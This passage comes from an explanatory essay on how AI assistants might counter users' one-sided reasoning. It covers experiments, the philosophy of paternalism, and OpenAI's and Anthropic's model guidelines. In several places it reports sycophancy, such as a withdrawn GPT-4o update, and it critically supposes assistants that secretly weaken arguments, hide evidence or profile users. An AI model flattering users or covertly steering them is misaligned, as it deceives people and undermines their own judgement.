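If Kahan is right that people defend some opinions out of loyalty to a group, meeting a fellow member who disagrees, or an outsider who agrees, might weaken the link between the opinion and the group. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk briefly with a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican. The chatbot either agreed or disagreed with the participant about an issue the participant had chosen.

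The researchers measured how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, on a scale of 0 to 100. Compared with talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, talking to an agreeing one from the other party reduced this gap by 5.3 points. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because people felt cooler towards their own side. Nearly all the effects had disappeared at a follow-up at least four weeks later.

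None of the chatbots made people's own positions more moderate or more extreme. Kim and colleagues regard this as good news because partisans can feel less hostile without anyone persuading them. It is less encouraging for reducing one-sided reasoning, because weakening the link between opinion and party apparently didn't lead people to reconsider the opinion. An assistant could use the same idea without pretending to belong to a party, for example by telling the analyst which supporters of congestion charges have doubts about her particular scheme, but there is no reason to expect from this experiment that doing so would change her view.

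### Considering the opposite

An assistant can also have users do the reasoning themselves by prompting them to imagine that they are wrong. This targets the habit of looking for faults mainly in unwelcome evidence. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this by asking people to judge new evidence about a social issue and, in a second task, to check an impression of someone's personality.

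In the first of two experiments by Lord and colleagues, which had 150 participants in total, some people had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This corrected their bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Appeals to fairness also did little for Taber and Lodge's students, whereas imagining the opposite result is a specific step that anyone can carry out.

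An assistant could easily prompt this step. Suppose the analyst pastes in a study that found no benefit from a congestion charge and asks for its flaws. The assistant lists them and asks which ones would have bothered her if the study had found a large benefit. If one flaw is that the study covered only one city, she may remember that two of her favourite studies did too.

The second group in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to a test with a current assistant. People who argued against their own view with the chatbot did not change their opinions more than people who wrote an essay against it alone. They also reported understanding the other side's perspective less well immediately afterwards, by 0.53 standard deviations. About 17 per cent of them never argued for the side they were given.

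But this is a poor test of considering the opposite, because the chatbot defended what the participants already believed throughout the conversation. An assistant that helped them build the opposing case might do much better. There are two hints of this in the data. People arguing against their own view did better on several measures when the chatbot was collaborative than when it was adversarial. Their general tendency to see things from other people's perspectives also rose slightly over the following two weeks, by 0.17 standard deviations. The second result comes from an unplanned analysis with ten people in the comparison group, so it is only a suggestion for further research.

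This behaviour could also fail because people can apparently list objections without giving them much weight. Most of Perkins's students kept their opinions even after prompts had led them to produce a fairly balanced list of arguments.

The assistant could also consider the opposite itself before replying. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes two ways of prompting language models to do this in the number-sequence game that starts with 2-4-6. The first is to tell the model to pick a property of the last sequence it tested and try one that is opposite in that respect, such as a falling sequence after a rising one. The second is to have the model track two rules with neutral names, DAX for sequences that fit the hidden rule and MED for those that don't. The feedback on each test is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a sequence that breaks the rule no longer looks like a failure.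 Neither method requires any effort from the user, but both were designed to improve the model's guesses, and a user who would prefer a different guess may still not be convinced by a better one.

### Doing the calculation

When evidence is numerical, the assistant can do the arithmetic so that the user doesn't stop at a welcome first impression. Gustafsson and colleagues gave participants the calculated percentages in both of their prayer-room experiments. The percentages reduced bias far more in the second experiment, which printed them in a table, than in the first, which included them in a written explanation. The researchers suspect that many participants in the first experiment didn't bother to read the several lines of text needed to find them.

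The next table shows how often people in the second experiment read the data correctly. The researchers compared people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to authority, tradition and social order. They expected high scorers to prefer data showing that prayer rooms increased extremism, and low scorers to prefer data showing the reverse.

| | Numbers only: congruent data | Numbers only: discordant data | With percentages: congruent data | With percentages: discordant data |
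|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 64% | 31% | 64% | 62% |
| Low scorers | 66% | 47% | 87% | 74% |

The gap fell from 33 points to 2 among high scorers and from 19 to 13 among low scorers. Each percentage is based on only about 40 people, so the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

Charts have been less successful at removing bias. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* tested 1,000 Americans on the original skin-cream or gun-ban data, shown either as a table or as two lines of equal length, coloured to show the proportions. People read the lines correctly 56 per cent of the time and the table 43 per cent. The abstract reports "75 percent greater accuracy", but that figure is the rise in the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy itself rose by about 30 per cent. The lines helped just as much with skin cream as with guns, and the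 study found no sign that they reduced political bias in particular.

The two studies may differ because one aid left the task harder than the other. People shown the coloured lines still did only slightly better than guessing, while accuracy in the second experiment rose from 51 to 72 per cent with the printed percentages. If an aid leaves most people unsure, they can still choose the answer they like. An assistant should therefore give the two percentages first and the explanation afterwards.

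The method works only for questions that a calculation can answer, and it doesn't correct for how someone chose the numbers. If the analyst pastes in figures from the three cities where a charge worked best, her case will look stronger than it is, even if the calculation is correct.

### Turning a statement into a question

A question that leans towards one answer can distort the reply, so an assistant could reword it before answering. *Ask Don't Tell*, by Dubois and colleagues, points to this remedy, since it reports less sycophancy when users asked a question than when they made a statement. If the analyst writes that the charge obviously works, the assistant would privately turn this into "Does the charge work?" and answer that.

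*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives examples of the assumptions that rewording has to remove from a question. "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" assumes that they are harmful. A neutral wording is "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?", and the answer is that they pass through the digestive system. The assumption can also be true, as when someone starts with "Given that it's harmless to eat watermelon seeds".

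In the *FramingQA* experiments, a correct suggestion from the user helped the models more than a wrong one usually hurt them. An expert's hunch is often useful information, so rewording a question to remove it may make the answer worse when the hunch is right. This could matter most for able users, if their hunches are more often correct. As a possible compromise, an assistant could answer the neutral question first and then check whether the user's suggestion changes the answer.

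All this evidence concerns what models write, not what people then believe. Rewording prompts as questions might have only a modest effect on beliefs, as broad search terms did in Leung and Urminsky's study. It also doesn't work when the user openly requests one side, because turning "Give me the ten best arguments for the charge" into a question would mean ignoring what she asked for.

### Tests on able people

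Most of these experiments were not designed to test whether a remedy works on high-ability people, and the few relevant results are based on different measures of ability.

| Behaviour | Tested on able people? |
|---|---|
| Supplying counterevidence | Partly: education made no clear difference to the effect |
| Arguing against the user | No |
| Considering the opposite | Yes, on experts, but without an assistant or a political topic |
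| Doing the calculation | Partly: researchers measured numeracy, but mainly to study bias |
| Turning a statement into a question | No: the tests measured models' answers |

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number that someone has just mentioned. In *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that when experts in a real-world setting listed arguments against the number, their estimates drifted less. The technique can therefore help even experts. But these experts presumably had no wish for the suggested number to be right, and someone who wants a conclusion to be true may think of weaker objections to it.

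In an exploratory analysis of their first experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues found no significant effect of numeracy on the political gap. But political subjects reduced accuracy more among highly numerate people, who read 88.5 per cent of skin-cream tables correctly but only 68.3 per cent of those about prayer rooms. In the second experiment, their accuracy fell less, from 85.4 to 75.4 per cent. Less numerate people showed no significant drop in either experiment, perhaps because they were already close to guessing. Numerate people may therefore also benefit from printed percentages, even though they could work them out.

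An unplanned analysis of the coloured-line data suggests otherwise. When the researchers used people's prior beliefs instead of their politics, more numerate people had a larger advantage on data that confirmed their beliefs, and the coloured lines did not change this. The same pattern appeared with skin cream, where few people probably had much at stake, so it probably reflects expectations more than motives. The participants also came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and overall their answers were no better than guessing. This is weak evidence for motivated numeracy, but it is a reason to test calculation aids on numerate people before relying on them.

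### Whether people accept a challenge

An assistant that counteracts one-sided reasoning won't help users who switch to a more agreeable one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed their views, one challenged them and one was neutral. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the affirming assistant. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

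People may still accept a challenging assistant despite these preferences. In a separate three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to one kind of assistant for 12 conversations. About 84 per cent of those with an assistant completed all 12, and those with a challenging one were not significantly more likely to drop out. Participants were paid, with a bonus for finishing, so this shows only that people will put up with a challenging assistant when they have a reason to. An analyst whose employer chooses her assistant may have a similar reason to keep using it.

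A more typical way for an assistant to challenge users is to put accuracy first. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions with an assistant, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. One version of the assistant had instructions to judge claims on their merits, point out problems and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, this version was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary version.

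People liked the assistant that disagreed with them less than the ordinary one. They rated it 3.76 out of five for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26. They also found it less respectful, although it had instructions to be respectful. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. If it was the wording, developers may be able to fix much of the problem. The ratings were still well above the middle of the scale, so most people presumably found the assistant tolerable.

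Confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6 per cent of those with the ordinary assistant, though the evidence for a difference became borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Across the whole experiment, average confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference among the four versions of the assistant. Instructing an assistant to be accurate is apparently not enough to stop most people from becoming more confident during a conversation.

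### Whether any skill lasts

People would need less help from assistants if they learned to correct their own reasoning. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026), Rani, Danry and colleagues followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each of three sessions, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with an assistant that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

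The assistant raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people failed to spot fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the assistant that day, fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. People may therefore have become tired or complacent after using the assistant and largely recovered by the next session.

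The study had no group without AI, so the decline could also be due to boredom with the task. Each person also judged only a handful of items per session. The study better supports the conclusion that people didn't improve at debunking fake news themselves after watching an assistant do it for three sessions.

Rani and colleagues found that participants whose assistant asked guiding questions tended to be more accurate when they started later sessions alone, while those whose assistant gave the answer immediately tended to be less accurate. The questions may not have caused this difference. The assistant responded differently to people who were already right, so good judges of news may have had different conversations. During the conversations themselves, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy, but the relationship was not significant. A developer may have to choose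 between correcting a user's belief now and helping them get better at correcting it themselves.

### A worked exchange

An assistant can combine several of these behaviours in one reply. None of the experiments above tested the combination, so the following example only illustrates how it might work.

The analyst writes that the congestion charge obviously works and asks for the ten best arguments in its favour. The assistant supplies all ten, as strongly as the evidence allows. It doesn't hide a rebuttal in each one, because she asked for a case and may have a good reason to want it. Nor does it agree that the charge obviously works. (Whether it should add anything she didn't ask for is a question about paternalism.)

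After the tenth argument, the assistant adds a short paragraph with the strongest objection it can find, which is that drivers avoiding the charge will use the roads around the zone, so the delays may move instead of disappearing. One specific objection is probably more useful to the user than ten vague ones, and in the conspiracy experiments a single tailored message had most of the effect of a conversation.

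The assistant then works out what evidence would decide the matter. In the forecast she has shared, the ministry predicts that 40,000 trips a day inside the zone will each take three minutes less. Another 100,000 trips a day are on the surrounding roads.

- time saved inside the zone: 40,000 × 3 = 120,000 minutes a day
- extra delay outside that would cancel this out: 120,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1.2 minutes per trip

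The charge saves time overall only if it slows the average trip outside the zone by less than 1.2 minutes. The assistant suggests looking at how journey times changed around a similar city after it introduced a charge, and comparing that with the change around a city that didn't introduce one. It also asks her to choose the cities and say what result would change her mind before she sees any figures. Otherwise she could decide that a city wasn't comparable because she disliked its results.

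Suppose she is 70 per cent confident that the charge will save time overall. Another city is an imperfect guide to her own, so she puts the chance that its extra delay was below the threshold at 80 per cent if her charge will save time, and 30 per cent if it won't. By Bayes' rule, a delay below the threshold should raise her confidence to 86 per cent, and a delay above it should lower her confidence to 40 per cent. Until she has the figures, she should stay at about 70 per cent, however persuasive she finds the ten arguments.

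A user who receives ten arguments followed by an objection can still ignore the objection. If she copies only the arguments into her memo, she will at least know that the objection exists, but her readers won't.

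## When correcting a user becomes paternalistic

In the worked exchange, the assistant gave the analyst her ten arguments for the congestion charge and then an objection she hadn't asked for. She might be grateful, or might resent being treated by software as if she couldn't be trusted with a one-sided list. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what paternalism is and when it is wrong.

### Interference, consent and motive

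Familiar examples of paternalism are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and doctors who keep a diagnosis from a patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or failing to do it, if this

1. interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
2. happens without that person's consent, and
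3. has no other motive than to promote that person's welfare, interests or values.

The definition doesn't say that paternalism is wrong. Plenty of people think helmet laws meet all three conditions and support them anyway.

The condition about motive rules out more than one might expect. If the assistant adds an objection because forty officials will act on the analyst's memo, it is protecting them, and she can't call that paternalism towards her, however much it annoys her. Nor is it paternalism when a company adds warnings to avoid lawsuits. (An assistant may not have motives in the ordinary sense, but the people who trained it to add objections did.)

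The encyclopedia also separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. If a man jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float, he is wrong about a fact, and a "weak" paternalist would stop him. If he jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important, only a "strong" paternalist would stop him. An assistant that tells the analyst delays may move to the roads around the zone is helping her reach her own goal of less congestion, but if it told her to care less about congestion and more about poor drivers, it would be trying to change that goal.

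*Soft paternalism* allows even less. John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's version, when people aren't acting fully voluntarily, others may give them information or point out flaws in their reasoning, but must respect any voluntary choice they then make. An assistant that mentions an objection once and then drops the subject does much the same.

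### Paternalism about beliefs

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea of *epistemic paternalism* in 1991, arguing that withholding evidence is sometimes better because it makes people more likely to reach the truth. One of his main examples was the courtroom, where judges keep hearsay, past crimes and testimony about the defendant's character from juries because jurors might give them too much weight. This breaks the intuitive principle that anyone who controls the evidence on a question should share all of it with the person who has to decide what to believe, if sharing it takes almost no effort.

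Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defined epistemic paternalism more broadly in 2013. He counted a practice as epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, in order to improve their beliefs. This covers making people look at evidence as well as keeping it from them.

Whether an assistant is being paternalistic can depend on the definition. An unrequested counterargument isn't epistemic paternalism on Goldman's narrow definition, because it adds evidence rather than withholding it. If an assistant silently left out a true but misleading statistic in favour of the charge so that the analyst wouldn't overrate it, that would clearly be epistemic paternalism on both definitions. Leaving out two unfavourable studies to please her would also withhold evidence, but the fault would be sycophancy, because the purpose wouldn't be to improve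 her beliefs.

Philosophers have objected to the idea on several grounds, including that Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions also cover practices that need no justification. Suppose a university hides the first examiner's mark from the second so that the second will judge the essay independently. If nobody consulted the second examiner, all three conditions hold, yet it's hard to see what the university has done wrong. So an assistant's behaviour could fit the definition without giving the user grounds for complaint.

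Another objection is that having one more true belief is usually a small benefit, which seems insufficient to justify interfering with someone's right to run their own inquiry. Where interference does seem justified, as in a criminal trial, the reason is often that a false belief would do great harm. In those cases, epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism that works through beliefs, and it needs the same kind of defence.

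A defender of correction can reply that if autonomy means living by one's own considered standards, and the analyst's standards include weighing both sides, a reminder to do so serves her autonomy. This is plausible for people who have such standards and have momentarily failed to meet them. But the argument is easy to abuse, because attributing a suitable standard to someone makes almost any interference with them look respectful.

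### Nudges and boosts

A *nudge* changes how options appear without removing any or making them much more expensive. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, call their view libertarian paternalism because it preserves choice while steering people towards goals they already have.

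Nudges work in very different ways, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. Lines painted closer together on a road make drivers slow down by creating an illusion of speed. Sunstein also counts reminders, warnings and satellite navigation as nudges, although these inform people. An assistant could influence the analyst in either way. It could put the weakest of the ten arguments first to make the whole case seem feeble, or it could raise the objection that delays may move outside the zone. If she found out why the arguments were in that order, she would have good reason to feel manipulated, but finding out that the assistant wanted her to know about the objection would not make the objection any weaker.

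A *boost* improves a person's ability to decide. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) presents boosts as an alternative to nudges, which steer people. Boosts partly answer the complaints that nudges do nothing for people's own agency and depend on the good intentions of whoever designs them. One boost would be teaching the analyst to ask whether a study's flaws would have bothered her if she had welcomed its result. She can use the question without the assistant, and can apply it to the assistant's own claims. But a boost takes effort from someone who may only want her memo finished, and a compulsory lesson in good reasoning could be more patronising than a plain correction.

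Supporters of nudging often argue that influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. An assistant likewise has to put some argument first and leave out most of what could be said. But that doesn't make every kind of influence equally acceptable. A developer can choose an order that the assistant would be willing to explain, such as strongest argument first, and use it whichever side the user is on.

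### Is an unrequested counterargument paternalistic?

The analyst's complaint could go like this:

1. Giving her a counterargument she didn't request interferes with how she inquires.
2. She didn't consent to it.
3. The assistant did it to improve her beliefs.
4. So it was epistemic paternalism, and the assistant shouldn't have done it.

Premise 1 is doubtful when she can ignore the addition, since she still has her ten arguments and can delete the rest. The encyclopedia's clear cases of interference include force, lying, imposed conditions and withholding information that someone has a right to have, and a skippable paragraph is none of these. But *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, which counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on their liberty. A paragraph can interfere with a decision because the reader can't undo having read it.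 Someone who has asked not to hear the result of a genetic test loses something if a doctor tells them anyway, and a novelist who wants to finish a draft before hearing criticism could say the same about getting it early.

Length matters too. If a paragraph takes the analyst 20 seconds to read and has a 5 per cent chance of saving her an hour of rewriting, it saves her three minutes on average, nine times as long as it takes to read. A stock warning of the same length that there are other points of view might have only a 0.5 per cent chance of saving her that hour. It would save her 18 seconds on average, less than the time it takes to read, so she would be better off without it. If the assistant puts 600 words of objections before every answer, or withholds the answer until she replies to them, she can no longer ignore them and premise 1 is true.

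Premise 2 depends on what asking for help implies. If she hired an accountant to prepare her tax return, she would expect to hear about a missing receipt without having to ask. She wants her memo to survive a meeting, so pointing out an objection that someone will raise there is arguably part of the help she requested. The assistant is presuming that she wants this, and she can tell it otherwise. It could also ask her in advance, for example by offering a setting such as "always give me the best objection." Choosing that setting would be explicit consent, and she could choose it calmly, before she has a conclusion to defend.

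Imagined consent is a weaker reason to correct a user than actual consent. Kunda's account implies that a motivated reasoner sincerely thinks she has been fair and so sees no need for a correction. She might consent to one if she understood her own reasoning better, but an assistant that acts on this guess can override almost anything she says. Her imagined consent can justify telling her something once. If she then says she doesn't want to hear more, her refusal should count for more than the guess.

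Premise 3 is also often false. The assistant may be protecting the memo's readers or simply doing the task properly. If she had asked whether the charge was a good idea, leaving out the main objection would have made the answer misleading, so the assistant would have had reason to include it without considering what was good for her.

The complaint also overlooks that leaving out the objection influences the user if she asked an open question and the assistant picked the facts to suit her. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways an assistant could steer someone. A sycophantic reply to an open question therefore interferes with her inquiry more than a candid one, because she can't look up an objection she has never heard of, and she could have ignored it if the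 assistant had included it.

Correcting a user is paternalistic when the correction is hard to avoid, when she has said she doesn't want it, or when the assistant influences her in a way it would have to hide. It isn't paternalistic to raise a short, relevant objection that she hasn't refused.

### Cases that test the answer

*A lawyer wants a one-sided brief.* The reader of a brief knows it is advocacy, and the other side has its own lawyer, so slipping rebuttals into the text would only undermine it. But the lawyer needs to know what the other side will argue, and in American courts she generally has to disclose binding authority that directly contradicts her client's position if her opponent has missed it. The assistant should therefore write the brief as strongly as it honestly can and list the weak points in a separate note to her. The analyst's memo looks similar, but no opposing lawyer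 will answer it, and its one-sidedness will mislead readers who take it for a neutral assessment.

A debate student has to defend a side chosen by a coin toss. She may not believe in that side, so arguing for it would not entrench a belief she favours. She may also be practising how to anticipate objections, and then an assistant that supplies them does the exercise for her. It could offer to play her opponent once she has finished.

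Suppose a physicist has spent ten years on a private theory and asks for help with the equations. The theory implies that starlight passing the Sun's edge bends by 0.87 arcseconds, but astronomers measure 1.75. He wants a true theory, so telling him this serves his goal, and staying silent to be tactful would waste more of his time. The assistant should show him the calculation, then help with the mathematics if he still wants help.

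His skill makes the conversation harder because he can add a term that doubles the bending, then another to repair what the first one broke, and an assistant that is good at algebra will help him do it. Each repair looks reasonable on its own. The assistant can tell him that this is the fourth adjustable constant he has added to save the theory, and ask what measurement would make him give it up. It shouldn't call the theory promising to keep him happy, or dismiss it because he works alone. If he stops sleeping or says that only he can see the truth, the assistant has reason to do more to protect his health. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company's guidance on self-harm has covered signs of delusion and mania since October 2025, and tells models to acknowledge these users' feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas.

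A user who writes "only arguments for" has explicitly refused counterarguments, and on an ordinary question like congestion charges the assistant should comply. It needn't include false arguments, since those won't help her. If she later asks whether the charge is a good idea, the refusal no longer applies, because she hasn't asked for a one-sided answer to that question. If she asks for only the arguments in favour of stopping her heart medication, the assistant should warn her anyway. This would be truly paternalistic, but it is justified because she could die.

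*A user asks about a contested moral question.* He says he opposes legal euthanasia because Dutch doctors must end the life of anyone who asks. The assistant can correct this, because Dutch law requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement and doctors may refuse. If he still opposes euthanasia after hearing this, the assistant has no similar basis for correcting him, but it can set out the best arguments on each side if he wants them. The difficulty is deciding which moral questions are contested. OpenAI's 2025 text tells models not to take a stance on euthanasia but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Most people today would agree with both instructions, but two centuries ago many would have considered slavery a contested question.

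An assistant might guess how intelligent a user is and treat them accordingly. It might spare people who write well the objections it gives everyone else, assuming they don't need them, or challenge them more, assuming clever people are better at fooling themselves. The evidence on ability supports neither policy. The protection that intelligence gives people on puzzles may not extend to politics, and nobody has shown that assistants entrench intelligent users' views more than other users'.

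The assistant's guesses about which users are highly able would also often be wrong. Suppose one user in five is highly able and the assistant classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. Out of 100 users, it would label 16 of the 20 able people as able, but also 16 of the other 80, so half of the people with the label would be misclassified. Users can't challenge a judgement they don't know about, and many would be insulted if they found out. It's fine for the assistant to adjust its vocabulary for someone who says she is new to statistics, but its private opinion of her shouldn't determine which objections she hears.

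### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* on October 29, 2026, basing the revision on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to the aim of a boost.

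Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". The spec also rejects a model that aims only for immediate approval. In OpenAI's example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model, much like Feinberg's soft paternalist, may raise reasons the user might regret sending it, but must not treat its prediction of that regret as a decision the user has already made.

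Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and the October 2025 text is more detailed about one-sided writing. It makes balance a default that users can switch off. A model should generally agree to argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion, such as in an essay in favour of limiting buildings to three storeys. The model shouldn't try to persuade people uninvited, but it may if someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." It should also be willing to disagree with users respectfully. These rules are compatible if disagreeing means giving a reason and not pressing the point.

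The 2025 text is weaker when an app's user and developer are different people. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When the user asks what the model believes, it gives a one-sided reply, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The text forbids third parties from customising ChatGPT in this way where it would undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. Outside ChatGPT, users depend more on the developer's honesty. Participants in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues were in this position, and they thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased.

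Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, reaches similar conclusions. It tells Claude not to flatter people, be sycophantic, or create false impressions, even through true statements or selective framing. Persuasive writing that a user has requested doesn't count as lying. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself, but it shouldn't pretend that the evidence is even when it isn't. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants help with it, Claude should generally put their autonomy ahead of their welfare.

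Mowshowitz thinks the main difference is that OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. The two documents would probably lead to much the same reply to the analyst's request. Both permit the ten arguments, and neither gives a precise rule for when to add an eleventh paragraph she didn't ask for. A rule is easier for outsiders to check. A model relying on judgement might cope better with the physicist, whose case changes during the conversation, but users would find such a model harder to predict.

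Written rules are also only evidence of what a company wants. OpenAI admits in its 2025 text that its models don't yet fully follow it. "Don't be sycophantic" was already among the defaults in February 2025, as Mowshowitz noted at the time in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Two months later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on measuring whether models follow their developers' published rules, discusses the episode.

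### One adviser for everyone

Even a well-meant correction can be wrong, and assistants have biases of their own. A biased assistant gives the same slanted correction to millions of people, who may take their agreement with one another as a sign that they are right.

Suppose eleven officials each consult a different adviser, accept the advice, and then vote. If each adviser is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000. If all eleven consult the same assistant, which is also wrong one time in ten, the majority will be wrong one time in ten. Each official's advice is as reliable as before, but the group has lost the disagreement that would have exposed the error. Anthropic's constitution notes that copies of a model make highly correlated choices and that consistent mistakes compound.

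One reply is that an assistant that doesn't correct users still influences them. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's leaning. This shared tendency could push people further towards what they already thought and so make their views diverge, whereas uniform correction would make them converge. The similarity between the models also gives reason to doubt that competition between companies will provide variety.

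It also matters whether assistants share a conclusion or a way of challenging users. If every assistant told users that congestion charges work, any mistake in that claim would spread everywhere. If every assistant instead gave users the best objection to their own view, supporters of the charge would hear about displaced traffic and opponents would hear about shorter journeys, so the same habit would push them in opposite directions. That could still pull people who are right towards the middle. On settled facts, such as the boiling point of water, assistants should correct everyone towards the same answer, and the resulting agreement is not a problem.

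Bias is harder to notice when it affects the assistant's choice of objections. An assistant might offer a serious study against one party's policy and a vague worry against the other's. Developers can test for this by sending the same request from both sides and asking people who don't know the test's purpose to rate the objections. Users can't easily do this, because each sees only their own conversation. Some of the influence may come from the company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't want to adjudicate morality broadly, and includes a promise not to use system messages, the instructions a company gives a model behind the scenes, to compromise objectivity. Outsiders have little way of checking whether the company keeps this promise.

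The objection is therefore strong against assistants that try to persuade people on contested values and any influence users can't see. It is much weaker against a calculation the analyst can repeat or a source she can open, because she and everyone else can check for mistakes.

### From least to most intrusive

The next table ranks what an assistant could do when a user's reasoning looks one-sided, with the condition that would justify each step.

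| Behaviour | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Do the task without endorsing the user's view | Honesty is enough |
| Offer to give the other side | The request is one-sided and the user hasn't declined |
| Add one short objection after the answer | It is specific, probably new to the user and could change the decision |
| Put the objection first, or ask a question before answering | The user chose this setting, or a mistake would be costly and hard to reverse |
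| Keep arguing after the user has declined | The user agreed to it beforehand, as in debate practice, or someone is in serious danger |
| Refuse the task openly | The result would seriously harm or deceive other people; the user's own one-sidedness isn't enough |
| Secretly weaken the arguments or hide evidence | Nothing, for an adult who is forming an opinion |

Secret interference is worse than open refusal because a user who is refused knows it and can go elsewhere. Goldman's example of the judge doesn't justify secret interference, since the rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides can challenge how the judge applies them, and an appeal court can overturn the result. An analyst whose assistant quietly weakened three of her ten arguments couldn't challenge the changes because she wouldn't know about them.
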